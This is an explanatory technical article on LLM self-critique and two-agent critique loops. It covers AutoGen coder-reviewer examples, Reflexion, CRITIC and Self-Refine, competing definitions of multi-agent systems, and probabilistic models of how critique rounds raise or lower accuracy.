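# Self-critique and two-agent critique loops in language models: how they differ from multi-agent systems and what they achieve

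## How a model criticises and revises its own answer

A large language model's first answer to a hard request often contains mistakes. A critique-and-revise loop is meant to correct them by running the model again. One run writes a draft, another comments on it, and a third rewrites it using the comments. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. In self-critique, the comments come from the model that wrote the draft. They can also come from a second agent, which may be a different model or the same model with different instructions. Researchers disagree on whether such a pair counts as a multi-agent system. Since 2023, they have studied when these loops improve an answer and whether a second agent contributes anything that self-critique does not.

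### Calls, contexts and agents

A model call is one run of a model on an input text to produce an output text. The context is everything the model can read during that call: instructions, earlier conversation, documents, and the results of tools such as a search engine. The prompt is the part of the context that states what the model should do. The weights are the learned numbers inside the model. They distinguish one model from another, and they don't change between calls in the loops described here. An agent is a model together with standing instructions, and often tools and a memory, which a program calls when it is that agent's turn. Two agents can use the same weights.

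By default, a model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Anthropic documents this for its Claude API, where a program must send the full conversation with each request. According to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, the earlier turns need not have come from Claude, so the program's developer decides what the conversation contains. A model reviewing its own work and a second agent reviewing it therefore differ only in which text the reviewing call receives and which weights process it.

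### The loop, call by call

In outline:

```
1. Draft      answer   = call(writing instructions, task)
2. Critique   critique = call(reviewing instructions, task, answer)
3. Stop?      if the critique approves, or no rounds remain: return answer
4. Revise     answer   = call(writing instructions, task, answer, critique)
              go to 2
```

Steps 1 and 4 call the generator, and step 2 calls the critic. Some designs leave out the written critique and ask only for a better version. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this direct refinement.

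Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. The first call produces this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The critic's call receives the reviewing instructions, the task and these six lines. Its output points out that the search starts from 0, so that for the list [-3, -1] the function returns 0, a number that is not in the list. It recommends starting from the first element and ends with the verdict REVISE. The third call receives the task, the old function and the review, and changes one line:

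```python
    best = numbers[0]
```

In the second round, the critic reads the new version, notes that [-3, -1] now gives -1, and answers APPROVE, so the program returns the function after four calls. But the approval is only model output and can miss bugs. The new version crashes on an empty list, and the loop catches this only if a critique mentions it.

Other loops end on a revision, so the final text is never reviewed. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used one call for the initial answer and two more for each round of correction, a review and then a revision, for a total of three calls after one round and five after two.

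Designers choose what the critic reads. If the critic reviews the draft in the conversation that produced it, its context includes the reasoning that led to any mistakes, whereas a review in a fresh context leaves that reasoning out. Confluent's *Improve Agent Output with Reflection Workflows*, the manual for a commercial product, lists what the software puts into the critic's prompt: the original task, the draft, the customer's evaluation criteria, a required response format, and rules for when to approve.

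### AutoGen's coder and reviewer

In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng first describes a single model that checks its own code for "correctness, style, and efficiency" and then rewrites it. Later he says he has "found it convenient" to create two agents, one prompted to produce good output and the other to give constructive criticism.

AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for programs made of several agents, has a standard example of such a pair on a manual page titled *Reflection*. The coder has standing instructions to write its thoughts and then the code. The reviewer has instructions to comment on correctness, efficiency and safety, suggest changes, and fill in a field with either APPROVE or REVISE. Ordinary code with no model in it passes the messages between them. It extracts the program from the coder's output and builds the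 reviewer's prompt from the task, the program, the previous review if there was one, and a request to check whether the coder dealt with that review. The coder's message also includes its thoughts, but the reviewer's prompt leaves them out. At each revision, the coder receives the task, its own earlier outputs with their thoughts, and every review so far. Both agents run on the same model, GPT-4o mini.

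The manual includes a complete run in which the task was to sum the even numbers in a list. The first draft was a one-line function that already did this. The reviewer's output described it as correct and efficient, asked for a check that the input is a list of integers, and returned REVISE. The coder added the check and the reviewer approved. The model read 1,105 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) and wrote 595 over the four calls. It read 101 and wrote 88 for the first draft alone, so the full run involved about nine times as much text. It is debatable whether the check made the function better for the user, since the task never mentioned invalid input.

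Microsoft names two stopping rules for the pattern, approval by the second agent and a maximum number of iterations. The sample code implements only the first, so the pair would run indefinitely if the reviewer kept returning REVISE. Another version, in Microsoft's *Teams*, uses both rules and ends the run when the word APPROVE appears or after five messages. Its critic also sees the entire conversation, unlike the reviewer in the sample code. The cap is needed when the example resumes a finished conversation without a new task, because the agents then exchange thanks and good wishes until they reach the five-message limit.

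In Confluent's product, if the loop reaches its cap before a draft is approved, the user gets the last draft anyway. A loop can also fail because the reviewer approves everything at first sight. *Feedback Loop*, from AG2, a project that split off from AutoGen, guards against this by giving the reviewer three objective rules, including one on the number of sentences and one on the length of the opening sentence, so that the first draft usually fails.

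AutoGen no longer gets new features because Microsoft has put it into maintenance mode, as VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* reported. Its successor reached version 1.0 in April 2026. The launch announcement by Microsoft (2026) again shows a writer and a reviewer, this time for an advertising line, but the sample ends with the reviewer's feedback, and the writer doesn't revise the line.

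### Where the criticism comes from

In one run in Microsoft's *Termination*, the manual's page on stopping rules, a critique loop worked as designed but achieved nothing. The task was to write a haiku about the weather in Paris. The draft opened with "Gentle rain whispers", which has the required five syllables. A syllable-counting program would have accepted the draft, but the critic counted four syllables in that line and proposed "Soft rain whispers down", which also has five. The writer adopted the new line, and the critic approved it and praised the change.

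That program would have been a different source of feedback, and the literature classifies critique loops mainly by where the feedback comes from. In self-critique, the model has only the task, its own answer and what its weights already contain, so a second pass adds computation but no information. A critic with different weights can have information that the generator lacks and may make different mistakes, but its feedback is still only a judgement. Papers differ on how to classify feedback from a separate model. Huang and colleagues count it as external, together with feedback from people and tools. Kamoi and colleagues treat whether the critic is the same model or another as a separate question from where the information comes from, and they place feedback from a stronger model alongside access to the correct answer.

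Tools and tests do add new information. The first version of the function above returns 0 when run on [-3, -1], whatever any model expected. But tests can miss errors, and a test suite without negative numbers would have passed the faulty function. Kamoi and colleagues also raise a fairness problem. A loop that consults a search engine while criticising could have consulted it while drafting, so an improvement over a draft written without search may show only that search helps. Code execution is less open to this objection, because a program has to be written before it can be run.

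Oracle feedback comes from a source that knows the correct answer. In some experiments the oracle only decides when to stop, without giving any criticism, so the model revises only its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues object that someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model, and they treat such scores as a measure of the oracle's performance. The setting is still useful as an upper bound. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, argues that a model that fails to improve even with the oracle will also fail without it.

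A made-up example shows how much an oracle can affect the score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and one round of critique and revision fixes 5 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 8 of the 80 right ones. The score falls to 77. If an oracle protects the right answers from revision, the same critic and revisions raise the score to 85. Further rounds widen the gap, because the loop without an oracle keeps exposing right answers to damage, while the loop with one retries only the wrong answers.

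The source of the feedback matters more than the number of rounds. A round helps only if the critique separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model did when it wrote the draft. Repeating a critique that cannot do this gives the model more chances to make the answer worse. Huang and colleagues argue that a critique is an addition to the prompt, and if it carries no information about the problem, it can lead the model away from an answer that was already the best it could give. Kamoi and colleagues likewise identify writing the feedback as the bottleneck, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could fix an error when told where it was but could not find it themselves.

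The argument has a limit, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a long logical formula. Finding true-or-false values that satisfy it can be very hard, but checking a proposed set is routine. A second pass can catch real errors in such tasks without outside help, and recent models gained most consistently from self-critique on them. Stav and colleagues suggest that a second pass might also help by reworking a long chain of reasoning or by weighing alternatives where several answers are acceptable. In these two cases, it is less clear what would keep the model from replacing a good answer with a worse one.

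### Three designs from 2023

Kamoi and colleagues trace predecessors of the basic loop of critique and revision to 2022, when prompts made a model revise its own harmful replies. Three methods from 2023 introduced most of the forms the loop still takes.

Self-Refine is the simplest form of self-critique. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), a single model writes the answer, the feedback and the refinement, with no additional training. It keeps revising the answer for a fixed number of rounds or until the quality stops changing. Self-Refine's contribution was its generality, because the same cycle applies to code, dialogue or mathematics with only the prompts changed.

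*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model retry the task with a lesson from its previous attempt, rather than revise its answer. An actor carries out the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection call reads the record of the attempt and the score, then writes down a lesson. The lesson is stored in memory and added to the actor's context when the task starts over. The model's weights don't change. In one example, the actor has to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated room. It picks up a mug from desk 1, where there is also a lamp, walks to desk 2 and twice tries to switch on a lamp that is not there. The reflection records that the lamp is on desk 1 and that the next attempt should start by finding the lamp. On the second attempt, the actor goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

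The memory usually holds one to three lessons, to keep the context short. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses this design, with a limit of three. Reflexion's evaluator varied by task. For household tasks, it could be a model's judgement or a fixed rule that triggered a reflection when the actor kept repeating an action to no effect or took more than 30 actions. For question answering, it compared the answer with the correct one, which is oracle feedback. For programming, it ran up to six tests that the model had written. This feedback is mixed, because the computer executes the tests but the model supplies the expected results. If the tests are too weak, a faulty program passes and the loop stops early, while a wrong test sends a correct program back for repair.

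*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) adds a tool to the critique step. The model consults the tool before commenting on an answer, and the tool's output becomes part of the critique. For factual questions, the model writes a search query, and the program returns an extract of at most 400 characters from the top Google result. The model can repeat this up to seven times before it settles on a correction. For mathematics problems that the model solves by writing a program, the tool is a code interpreter. The loop ends when the model judges the answer correct or the rounds run out. In question answering, the limit was three corrections, and the loop stopped earlier if the answer stayed the same twice in a row. Gou and colleagues also built a version without the search engine, which uses the same prompts but has the model write the "evidence" itself. Both versions follow the same steps,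 so any difference between their scores reflects where the evidence came from.

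## When two agents count as a multi-agent system

In the AutoGen manual, Microsoft describes reflection as one model output followed by a second that comments on it, and implements it as a pair of agents. Whether such a pair is a multi-agent system depends on the definition. Some definitions require little more than two prompts, while others exclude most of what developers have built from language models. A finding that "multi-agent systems" beat single models, or lose to them, may therefore not apply to a generator and a critic.

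### Broad and narrow definitions

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, listed four properties of a software agent that they considered fairly uncontroversial. An agent is autonomous, meaning it works without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, meaning it can communicate with other agents. It is reactive, responding in good time to changes in its surroundings, and pro-active, pursuing goals on its own initiative. AutoGen's reviewer communicates with the coder and reacts to the code it receives. But it has little autonomy, because ordinary code decides when it runs and what it reads.

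Wooldridge and Jennings defined the single agent and deliberately left out societies of agents. Other researchers in the 1990s described a multi-agent system as a loose network of problem solvers that work together on problems none of them has the ability or knowledge to solve alone. Each agent has incomplete information, no component controls the whole system, the data are stored in several places, and the agents run without waiting for one another. A critique loop fits this description poorly because one program controls both roles and calls them in a fixed order.

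*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition written for the age of language models that is easier to meet. It lists six features, but only two are firm requirements. The agents must make independent decisions, and they must interact through messages or by changing a shared environment. The other four are qualified by "may" or "typically". Agents may hold private information, and they typically have varying degrees of autonomy, pursue their own or delegated objectives, and can adapt to their environment or to one another. A generator and a critic interact, but it is less clear whether the critic's verdict is an independent decision when both roles run on the same model. A shared goal doesn't disqualify the pair, because the definition explicitly covers cooperative teams built for a specific task. This breadth suits security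 research, where the concern is that individually safe agents may form an unsafe system.

The survey *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes single-agent from multi-agent systems by what their designers focus on. Designers of single-agent systems focus on the agent's internal mechanisms and its interaction with the outside world, while designers of multi-agent systems emphasise diverse agent profiles, interaction between agents, and collective decisions. A profile describes an agent's role, abilities and constraints. The designer can write it directly, so instructions for a coder and a reviewer would give two profiles. Yet the survey cites Reflexion, which has three separate roles, as an example of what a single agent can do. It treats debate, in which several model instances criticise one another's answers, as a form of communication between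 agents.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives the broadest and most formal definition. It defines an agent as a combination of a model, a prompt and a set of tools, and a multi-agent workflow as a graph whose arrows show where each agent's output goes. The paper lists reviewers among the common roles. Taken literally, this definition includes even Self-Refine, because Self-Refine uses different prompts for writing, criticising and revising.

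Everyday usage is no more settled. In toolkits such as AutoGen, an agent is a unit of the program with its own instructions and message handling, so a generator and a critic count as two agents. Andrew Ng's *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection* lists reflection and multi-agent collaboration separately among four design patterns, although he builds reflection with two agents when that is convenient. In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 5, Multi-Agent Collaboration*, he finds the quality of multi-agent output hard to predict, especially when agents interact freely and have several tools, and calls reflection more reliable. That comparison makes sense only if a two-agent critique loop still counts as reflection. He seems to distinguish the two patterns by how freely the agents interact rather than by how many there are.

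Researchers who compare methods using equal amounts of computing usually classify self-refinement as single-agent and debate as multi-agent. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues keep the prompts, tools and amount of computing constant and vary the coordination. This avoids some of the difficulty of defining "multi-agent", because they test a specific change in how the work is organised.

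### The case for a stricter definition

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that much of the recent literature uses the vocabulary of multi-agent research without its content. Their argument starts from the properties in co-author Wooldridge's 1995 paper. They accept that agents built on language models are reactive and can be pro-active, but find their social ability lacking. Developers train the models in isolation to answer users, then assign them roles through prompts or further training. Any cooperation comes from the surrounding program, for example when it pastes one model's output into another's prompt, as in a critique loop.

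Another objection is that the agents in a critique loop take turns. In classical systems, agents act concurrently and have to cope with messages that arrive while they are busy. La Malfa and colleagues searched the literature from 2022 to 2025 and found only 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed such asynchronous interaction, which they compare with a list of more than 1,400 papers in the field. They want sequential calls to be the exception. This seems too demanding for critique loops, because a reviewer has to wait for something to review, and a human author and referee count as two agents even though they also take turns.

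The paper also cites failures of coordination. In CAMEL, a system in which two models prompt each other through a task, the models sometimes swapped roles, repeated instructions or got stuck in endless exchanges, much like the AutoGen pair that kept thanking each other. Another cited study traced 37% of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination or misalignment between the agents. These results are good evidence that language models coordinate badly, but weaker evidence about whether they form a multi-agent system, since such a system can be badly coordinated. The scripted roles are the stronger argument, because they bear on whether the second agent decides anything for itself.

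La Malfa and colleagues also set out the opposing view. The major toolkits treat agents as components that an orchestrating program manages, and their makers see no need for special social training. If predefined workflows can do the task, a developer has little reason to want more independent agents. The strict view still allows some systems built on language models to count as multi-agent systems. In the keynote abstract *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) recalls that the field decades ago pictured a team of experts in different areas solving a problem that none of them could solve alone. He says that DeepMind's co-Scientist, a system for developing research hypotheses, has exactly this structure. Chopra (2025), in *What is a Multi-Agent System?*, shares the complaint that researchers relabel orchestrated applications as multi-agent systems, and emphasizes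 how agents interact rather than how capable each one is.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg proposes a more usable test in *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?* (2024). At least some of the agents must have a private state that persists between calls and that the other agents can't observe. Using different prompts, tools or models is not enough, and neither is running several calls in parallel. Goldberg classifies a system that merges several opinions into a consensus as an ensemble, a standard technique with its own theory, and worries that calling it multi-agent leads people to overlook that theory.

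Goldberg's main example is a coder with a verifier. If the verifier starts afresh each time and sees only the current code, it works like an ordinary function, which keeps nothing between calls. If it also consults its earlier comments, a saved copy of the previous version and the results of its earlier checks, the pair is a multi-agent system. The memory may help the verifier notice that the coder ignored a comment, though old material can also mislead it. Goldberg concedes that the boundary is not sharp in software, because a function can return its memory with its result and receive it again at the next call. He also thinks a single agent with one shared memory may be stronger than several agents with separate ones, since each part of the work can draw on everything known so far.

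AutoGen's pair is a borderline case by this test. The reviewer's memory of its previous review isn't private, because the coder has read that review too. The coder's thoughts are closer to a private state, because the reviewer never sees them. The pair might therefore qualify because of what the coder remembers, although most people would expect the reviewer to be the independent second agent.

### Why the label alone changes nothing

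Suppose the generator and the critic share weights. One developer writes a program with two agents, and another writes one with a single agent that switches between two sets of instructions. If both programs send the same text to the model at every call, their outputs have the same probability distribution.

The argument goes one call at a time. With fixed weights and sampling settings, the input text determines how likely the model is to produce each possible output. In the first call, both programs send the writing instructions and the task, so every draft is equally likely under either program. Given a particular draft, both send the reviewing instructions, the task and that draft, so every critique is equally likely too. The same reasoning covers the revision and any further rounds. For one round:

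```
P(draft, critique, revision | task) =
    p(draft    | writing instructions, task)
  × p(critique | reviewing instructions, task, draft)
  × p(revision | writing instructions, task, draft, critique)
```

p stands for the model's probabilities, and the same p appears in all three lines because the weights are the same. The product does not depend on how many agents the developer had in mind.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proves this more generally, for any workflow whose agents share a model. The proof assumes that tools behave deterministically, that the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and tool results, and that the model either picks its words by a fixed rule or uses the same random numbers in both versions of the workflow. The last condition is stricter than necessary, because independent random sampling with the same settings also gives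 each output the same probability in both versions, although two particular runs may differ.

The requirement of identical text is harder to meet because a chat model's input includes markers that show who wrote each passage. AutoGen's coder receives its earlier drafts as its own turns in a conversation, whereas the reviewer receives the code in a message from someone else. The two inputs differ even if every word of the draft is the same, so the argument no longer guarantees the same output.

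The paper's experiments illustrate how much the text matters. They compared running workflows with separate calls and running them as a single conversation in which one model played every role. The workflows came from two automatic design methods, AFlow and OneFlow. With GPT-4o mini, the scores of OneFlow's workflows differed by at most 0.7 points between the two setups across six benchmarks. AFlow's workflows did worse as a single conversation on four of the six. The largest drop, from 72.1 to 68.4 on the question-answering test HotpotQA, was much larger than the variation between runs. With a smaller model, Qwen-3 8B, running AFlow's workflow as a single conversation improved its score on the programming test HumanEval from 86.8% to 90.5%.

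These differences don't contradict the proof, because the model received different text in the two versions. The single conversation kept the entire history and added each role's instructions at the end, so a role's input could include text that a separate agent wouldn't have received. In the Qwen test, the average input for AFlow's workflow rose from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens. The experiments therefore measured the effect of giving every role the whole conversation, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

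Two programs with identical outputs can still differ in how much computation they need. A model that continues a conversation can reuse stored calculations for the text it has already processed, but a different model can't use them. In the Qwen test, the time saved by this reuse roughly offset the time added by longer inputs. AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds per problem instead of 55.0, and OneFlow's took 4.8 instead of 4.3.

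Wooldridge and Jennings discuss an older version of the same point. We can consistently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but the description adds nothing because we already understand the switch well enough without it. Calling a critic an agent also adds nothing if the program sends the same text to the same weights. The critique may still improve the answer considerably, whatever we call the critic.

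### What can make the critic different

A second agent can affect the result only by changing something held fixed in the equivalence argument. The easiest thing to change is what the critic reads. A critic with a fresh context may avoid repeating the generator's mistakes, but it also can't see the useful parts of the generator's reasoning, such as why it made an unusual choice.

Models with different weights compute different output probabilities from the same text, but combining models does not automatically improve results. In a pilot experiment, *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* used AFlow to design workflows that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the six benchmarks, the mixed workflows beat the better of AFlow's two single-model versions by at most half a point, and on HumanEval they did worse than both. The experiment tested only one automatic design method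 with two small models, so it is weak evidence about a carefully chosen critic.

The critic can also differ from the other agent in the tools it has, but a single agent could use the same tools. A fair test of whether the second agent helps therefore gives the single-agent and two-agent versions the same tools.

Goals are harder to separate. A critic prompted to find faults has a different instruction, but both roles still serve the user's aim of getting a good answer. Goals differ more clearly if the two agents represent people with different interests, as in a negotiation, or if training rewards them for different outcomes.

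An agent's power to stop or refuse is easy to overlook because it depends on the surrounding code. In AutoGen's sample program, the reviewer can withhold approval indefinitely, but the coder can't contest a review. If the coder replied with an argument and no code, the program would halt with an error, because it expects a block of code in every reply. The coder could resubmit the old code and put its objection in its thoughts, but the reviewer would never receive the objection.

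Four common designs differ on these points as follows:

| Criterion | Self-Refine | Coder and reviewer sharing a transcript | Generator and evaluator with its own context and tools | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the critic reads | The task and the current answer | The whole conversation | The task, the finished work and the results of its own checks | Its own earlier answers and those of the other debaters |
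| Private memory between calls | None for the critic | None | Possible, if the evaluator keeps notes or test records | Little, if the debaters exchange their full answers |
| Weights | Same | Often the same | Same or different | Same or different |
| Tools | None in the basic form | Often none | The evaluator's own, such as a test runner | Usually none |
| Goals | One goal, with a prompt for each step | One goal, two roles | One goal, with separate standards for acceptance | One goal, or assigned sides in some versions |
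| Power to stop or refuse | The feedback can end the loop | The reviewer's approval ends the loop | The evaluator can reject the work | Usually none for a single debater |

Systems labeled multi-agent don't always separate their agents more than systems labeled single-agent. Self-Refine counts as a single-agent method, but its critic sees less of the generator's work than a reviewer in Microsoft's AutoGen group chat, where all participants share one context. Debate counts as multi-agent, but debaters with the same weights who read each other's full answers have little private information, and if a vote decides the outcome, Goldberg would probably call the system an ensemble. An evaluator with its own records and tools, like the one Anthropic uses for software projects, can more reasonably be called independent than Self-Refine's critic or these debaters. It would still fail the strictest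 standard, because a program scripts its role and decides when it runs.

The line between self-critique and a multi-agent system is therefore a matter of degree, and a design can resemble a multi-agent system in some respects but not others. To judge whether a second agent helps, it is more useful to know which of these properties an experiment changed than which label it used. Experiments on self-critique keep the same weights and mainly vary the task, the number of rounds and the source of feedback. Studies that add another critic vary what it reads or which weights it uses. Comparisons with equal compute vary the number of calls and how the agents communicate, while training experiments change the weights and sometimes reward the two roles differently. Working software systems often change the context, the tools and the power to reject work all at once, so it is hard to trace an improvement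 to any one of them.

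## What mathematical models predict about critique and revision

A round of critique and revision can change a score only by turning wrong answers into right ones or right answers into wrong ones. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the rates of these two changes to predict the score after any number of rounds. The theory doesn't explain why one critic should have better rates than another. Other researchers have tried to explain this using information theory and the errors that models make in long contexts.

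### Two rates and a limit

Yang and colleagues define the confidence level (CL) as the chance that a right answer stays right after a round, and the critique score (CS) as the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a round made 8 of 80 right answers wrong and corrected 5 of 20 wrong ones, so CL was 0.90 and CS was 0.25.

An answer that is right after a round was either right before and survived, or wrong before and got fixed. If Acc_t is the share of right answers after t rounds, and Acc_0 the share among the first drafts, then:

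```
Acc_t = Acc_(t-1) × CL + (1 − Acc_(t-1)) × CS
```

To find where repeated rounds lead, look for an accuracy that a round leaves unchanged. Setting Acc_t equal to Acc_(t-1) and solving gives the limit. Subtracting the limit from both sides of the recurrence then shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance by CL − CS:

```
limit = CS / (1 − CL + CS)
Acc_t = limit − (CL − CS)^t × (limit − Acc_0)
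```

The distance shrinks towards zero as long as CL is larger than CS and neither is exactly 0 or 1. The starting accuracy has no effect on the limit. A model that starts above the limit will fall towards it, although Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound.

A round raises the score only if it fixes more answers than it spoils:

```
(1 − Acc) × CS > Acc × (1 − CL)
```

This condition holds exactly when accuracy is below the limit. So if the rates stay constant, the first round shows whether later rounds will raise or lower accuracy.

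Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. With a careful critic (CL = 0.95, CS = 0.20), it keeps 57 of its right answers and fixes 8 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 65 correct. With a careless critic (CL = 0.85, CS = 0.10), it keeps 51 and fixes 4, for a total of 55. The gap widens in later rounds. An oracle that protects every right answer sets CL to 1, and the table shows the effect for both critics.

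| Rounds | Careful critic | Careful critic with oracle | Careless critic | Careless critic with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 68% | 55% | 64% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 74.4% | 51.3% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 86.9% | 44.7% | 76.4% |
| Limit | 80% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

After five rounds, the careless critic with an oracle does slightly better than the careful critic without one. With CL at 1, the formula becomes Acc_t = 1 − (1 − CS)^t × (1 − Acc_0), which approaches 100% over repeated rounds for any CS above zero, even if the model is only guessing. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) notes that on a four-option question, a model told its answer is wrong will be right a third of the time if it picks randomly from the other three. In its experiments, telling five models whether their first answer was correct raised their scores by only 1.1 to 7.4 points over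 unaided reflection.

### Why strong models have more to lose

The break-even condition gets much harder to meet as accuracy rises. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) rewrites it as a requirement that CS / (1 − CL) exceed Acc / (1 − Acc). That threshold is 3 for a model with 75% accuracy and 19 for one with 95%. At 95% accuracy, a loop that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers the score even if it fixes every wrong one.

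*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.1 points on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test. Both models fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers, though the small model spoiled 19.1% of its right ones and the large model only 5.4%. The small model still gained more because it started at 17% accuracy and had mostly wrong answers to work on, while the large one started at 89%. If these rates stayed constant with repeated revision, accuracy would approach about 65% for the small model and 87% for the large one.

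In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng independently reached the same break-even condition and tested it on seven models. The models that avoided losing accuracy were those that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. Liu and Meng then prompted GPT-4o mini to verify its answer first. Its rate of introducing errors fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. Preventing new errors kept the score roughly where it began, and a larger gain would also have required a higher CS.

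Many published results don't include enough detail to calculate the two rates. Reitich tries to infer them from an experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on 200 arithmetic problems fell from 191 to 183 after a round of self-correction. The model may have changed eight correct answers to wrong ones and fixed none, or changed 17 correct answers to wrong ones and fixed all nine that were wrong at first. CS could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

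### How well the recurrence holds

Yang and colleagues estimated CL and CS from a single round, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and compared the predictions with measured accuracy. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight datasets covering arithmetic, programming, general knowledge and reading. The predicted curves followed the measured ones closely. In another test, they supplied Llama3-8B with a mix of right and wrong first answers so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Its accuracy converged to the same value each time, as the theory predicts.

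Yang and colleagues used eight models and eight datasets but ran only some of the 64 possible combinations, because running them all was too expensive. Their experiments tested direct refinement, in which the program gave the model its previous answer and asked the question again, without a written critique. If a critic wrote comments, the rates could change more from round to round, for instance because the critic ran out of useful things to point out.

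The recurrence also assumes that the model sees only its latest answer, but AutoGen's coder receives all its earlier drafts and every review. Reitich tested a related assumption by chaining two different revision steps and checking whether the rates of each step, measured separately, predicted the combined result. The predictions were fairly accurate on average, but in one group of tasks a predicted probability was off by 0.13, because the outcome of the second step depended on more than whether the answer was right or wrong after the first.

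A more serious problem is that CS is an average over questions of different difficulty. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, and a revision succeeds 40% of the time on 50 of the questions and never on the other 50. CS is then 0.20. Suppose also that an oracle prevents right answers from being revised. The first round fixes 20 answers. Only 30 of the remaining 80 wrong answers are to solvable questions, so CS drops to 0.15. After another round it is about 0.11. The recurrence with a constant CS predicts that all 100 answers will eventually be right, but 50 of them never will be. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B, which suggests that this effect was small in their tests. It should be weakest on multiple-choice questions, where any guess can succeed, and stronger on open problems that a model can't solve.

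*Reflection or Re-Generation?* found that further passes, up to five, added almost no information after the first revision. This could mean that CS falls as the easy corrections run out. The result would also fit constant CL and CS with similar values, because accuracy then gets near its limit in one round.

The two rates can also change within a single language model. Yang and colleagues show that adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy limit on GSM8K below its starting accuracy, so its score fell with each round. Zhang tested five revision instructions with 11 models on BoolQ, keeping the first answers the same. All five reduced average accuracy, the neutral one least, and wording that pushed harder for a change spoiled more answers than it fixed. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. Llama 3.2 broke 28 of them when it worked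 alone and 100 when it also received material written by another model, Mistral. A calculation based on CL and CS is therefore reliable only for the prompt, tasks and inputs used to measure them.

### Using the recurrence to decide when to revise

An average can also hide that revision helps on some questions and hurts on others. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same recurrence to one question at a time. Small neural networks estimate the two rates for that question and the chance that the model's first answer is right. The program skips revision if that chance is at or above the limit, with a margin for errors in the theory.

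*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the recurrence to argue for very long runs on problems that a model rarely solves at first. Suppose each round fixes a wrong answer 3% of the time and spoils a right one 1% of the time. From a start of zero, the chance of a right answer rises to 25% after 10 rounds and 65% after 50, approaching a limit of 75%. The paper's argument requires only that improvement be more likely than degradation, which puts the limit above 50%. That is enough to help a model that starts near zero, but more rounds could still lower the accuracy of one that starts at 90%.

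The recurrence has no term for the number of agents, so a second agent matters only if it changes CL or CS, and it can make them worse. Reitich gave two small models, Mistral and Llama, the same 500 arithmetic problems and had each solve them again after reading the other's worked solutions. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after reading Llama's solutions, while Llama's fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after reading Mistral's. Mistral's improved score was only 1.4 points higher than Llama's score alone.

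### Whether a critique can add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that dividing work between agents helps. It rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, including its reasoning so far, and M a message that another agent computes from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much reading C reduces the uncertainty about Y. Because M depends on Y only through C,

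```
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
```

An agent that makes the best possible use of C makes no more errors than one that makes the best possible use of M. For any agent that answers after reading M, a single agent with access to C could write the same message with the same probabilities and answer from it in the same way, so it would be wrong equally often. Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent with the full context has the advantage in principle, and the results of their experiments with equal reasoning budgets mostly support this.

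In a critique loop, the generator usually keeps the task and its draft when it receives the critique. If the critic has no tools and works only from that same material, the theorem predicts that an ideal reader would learn nothing from the critique and would do equally well with or without it.

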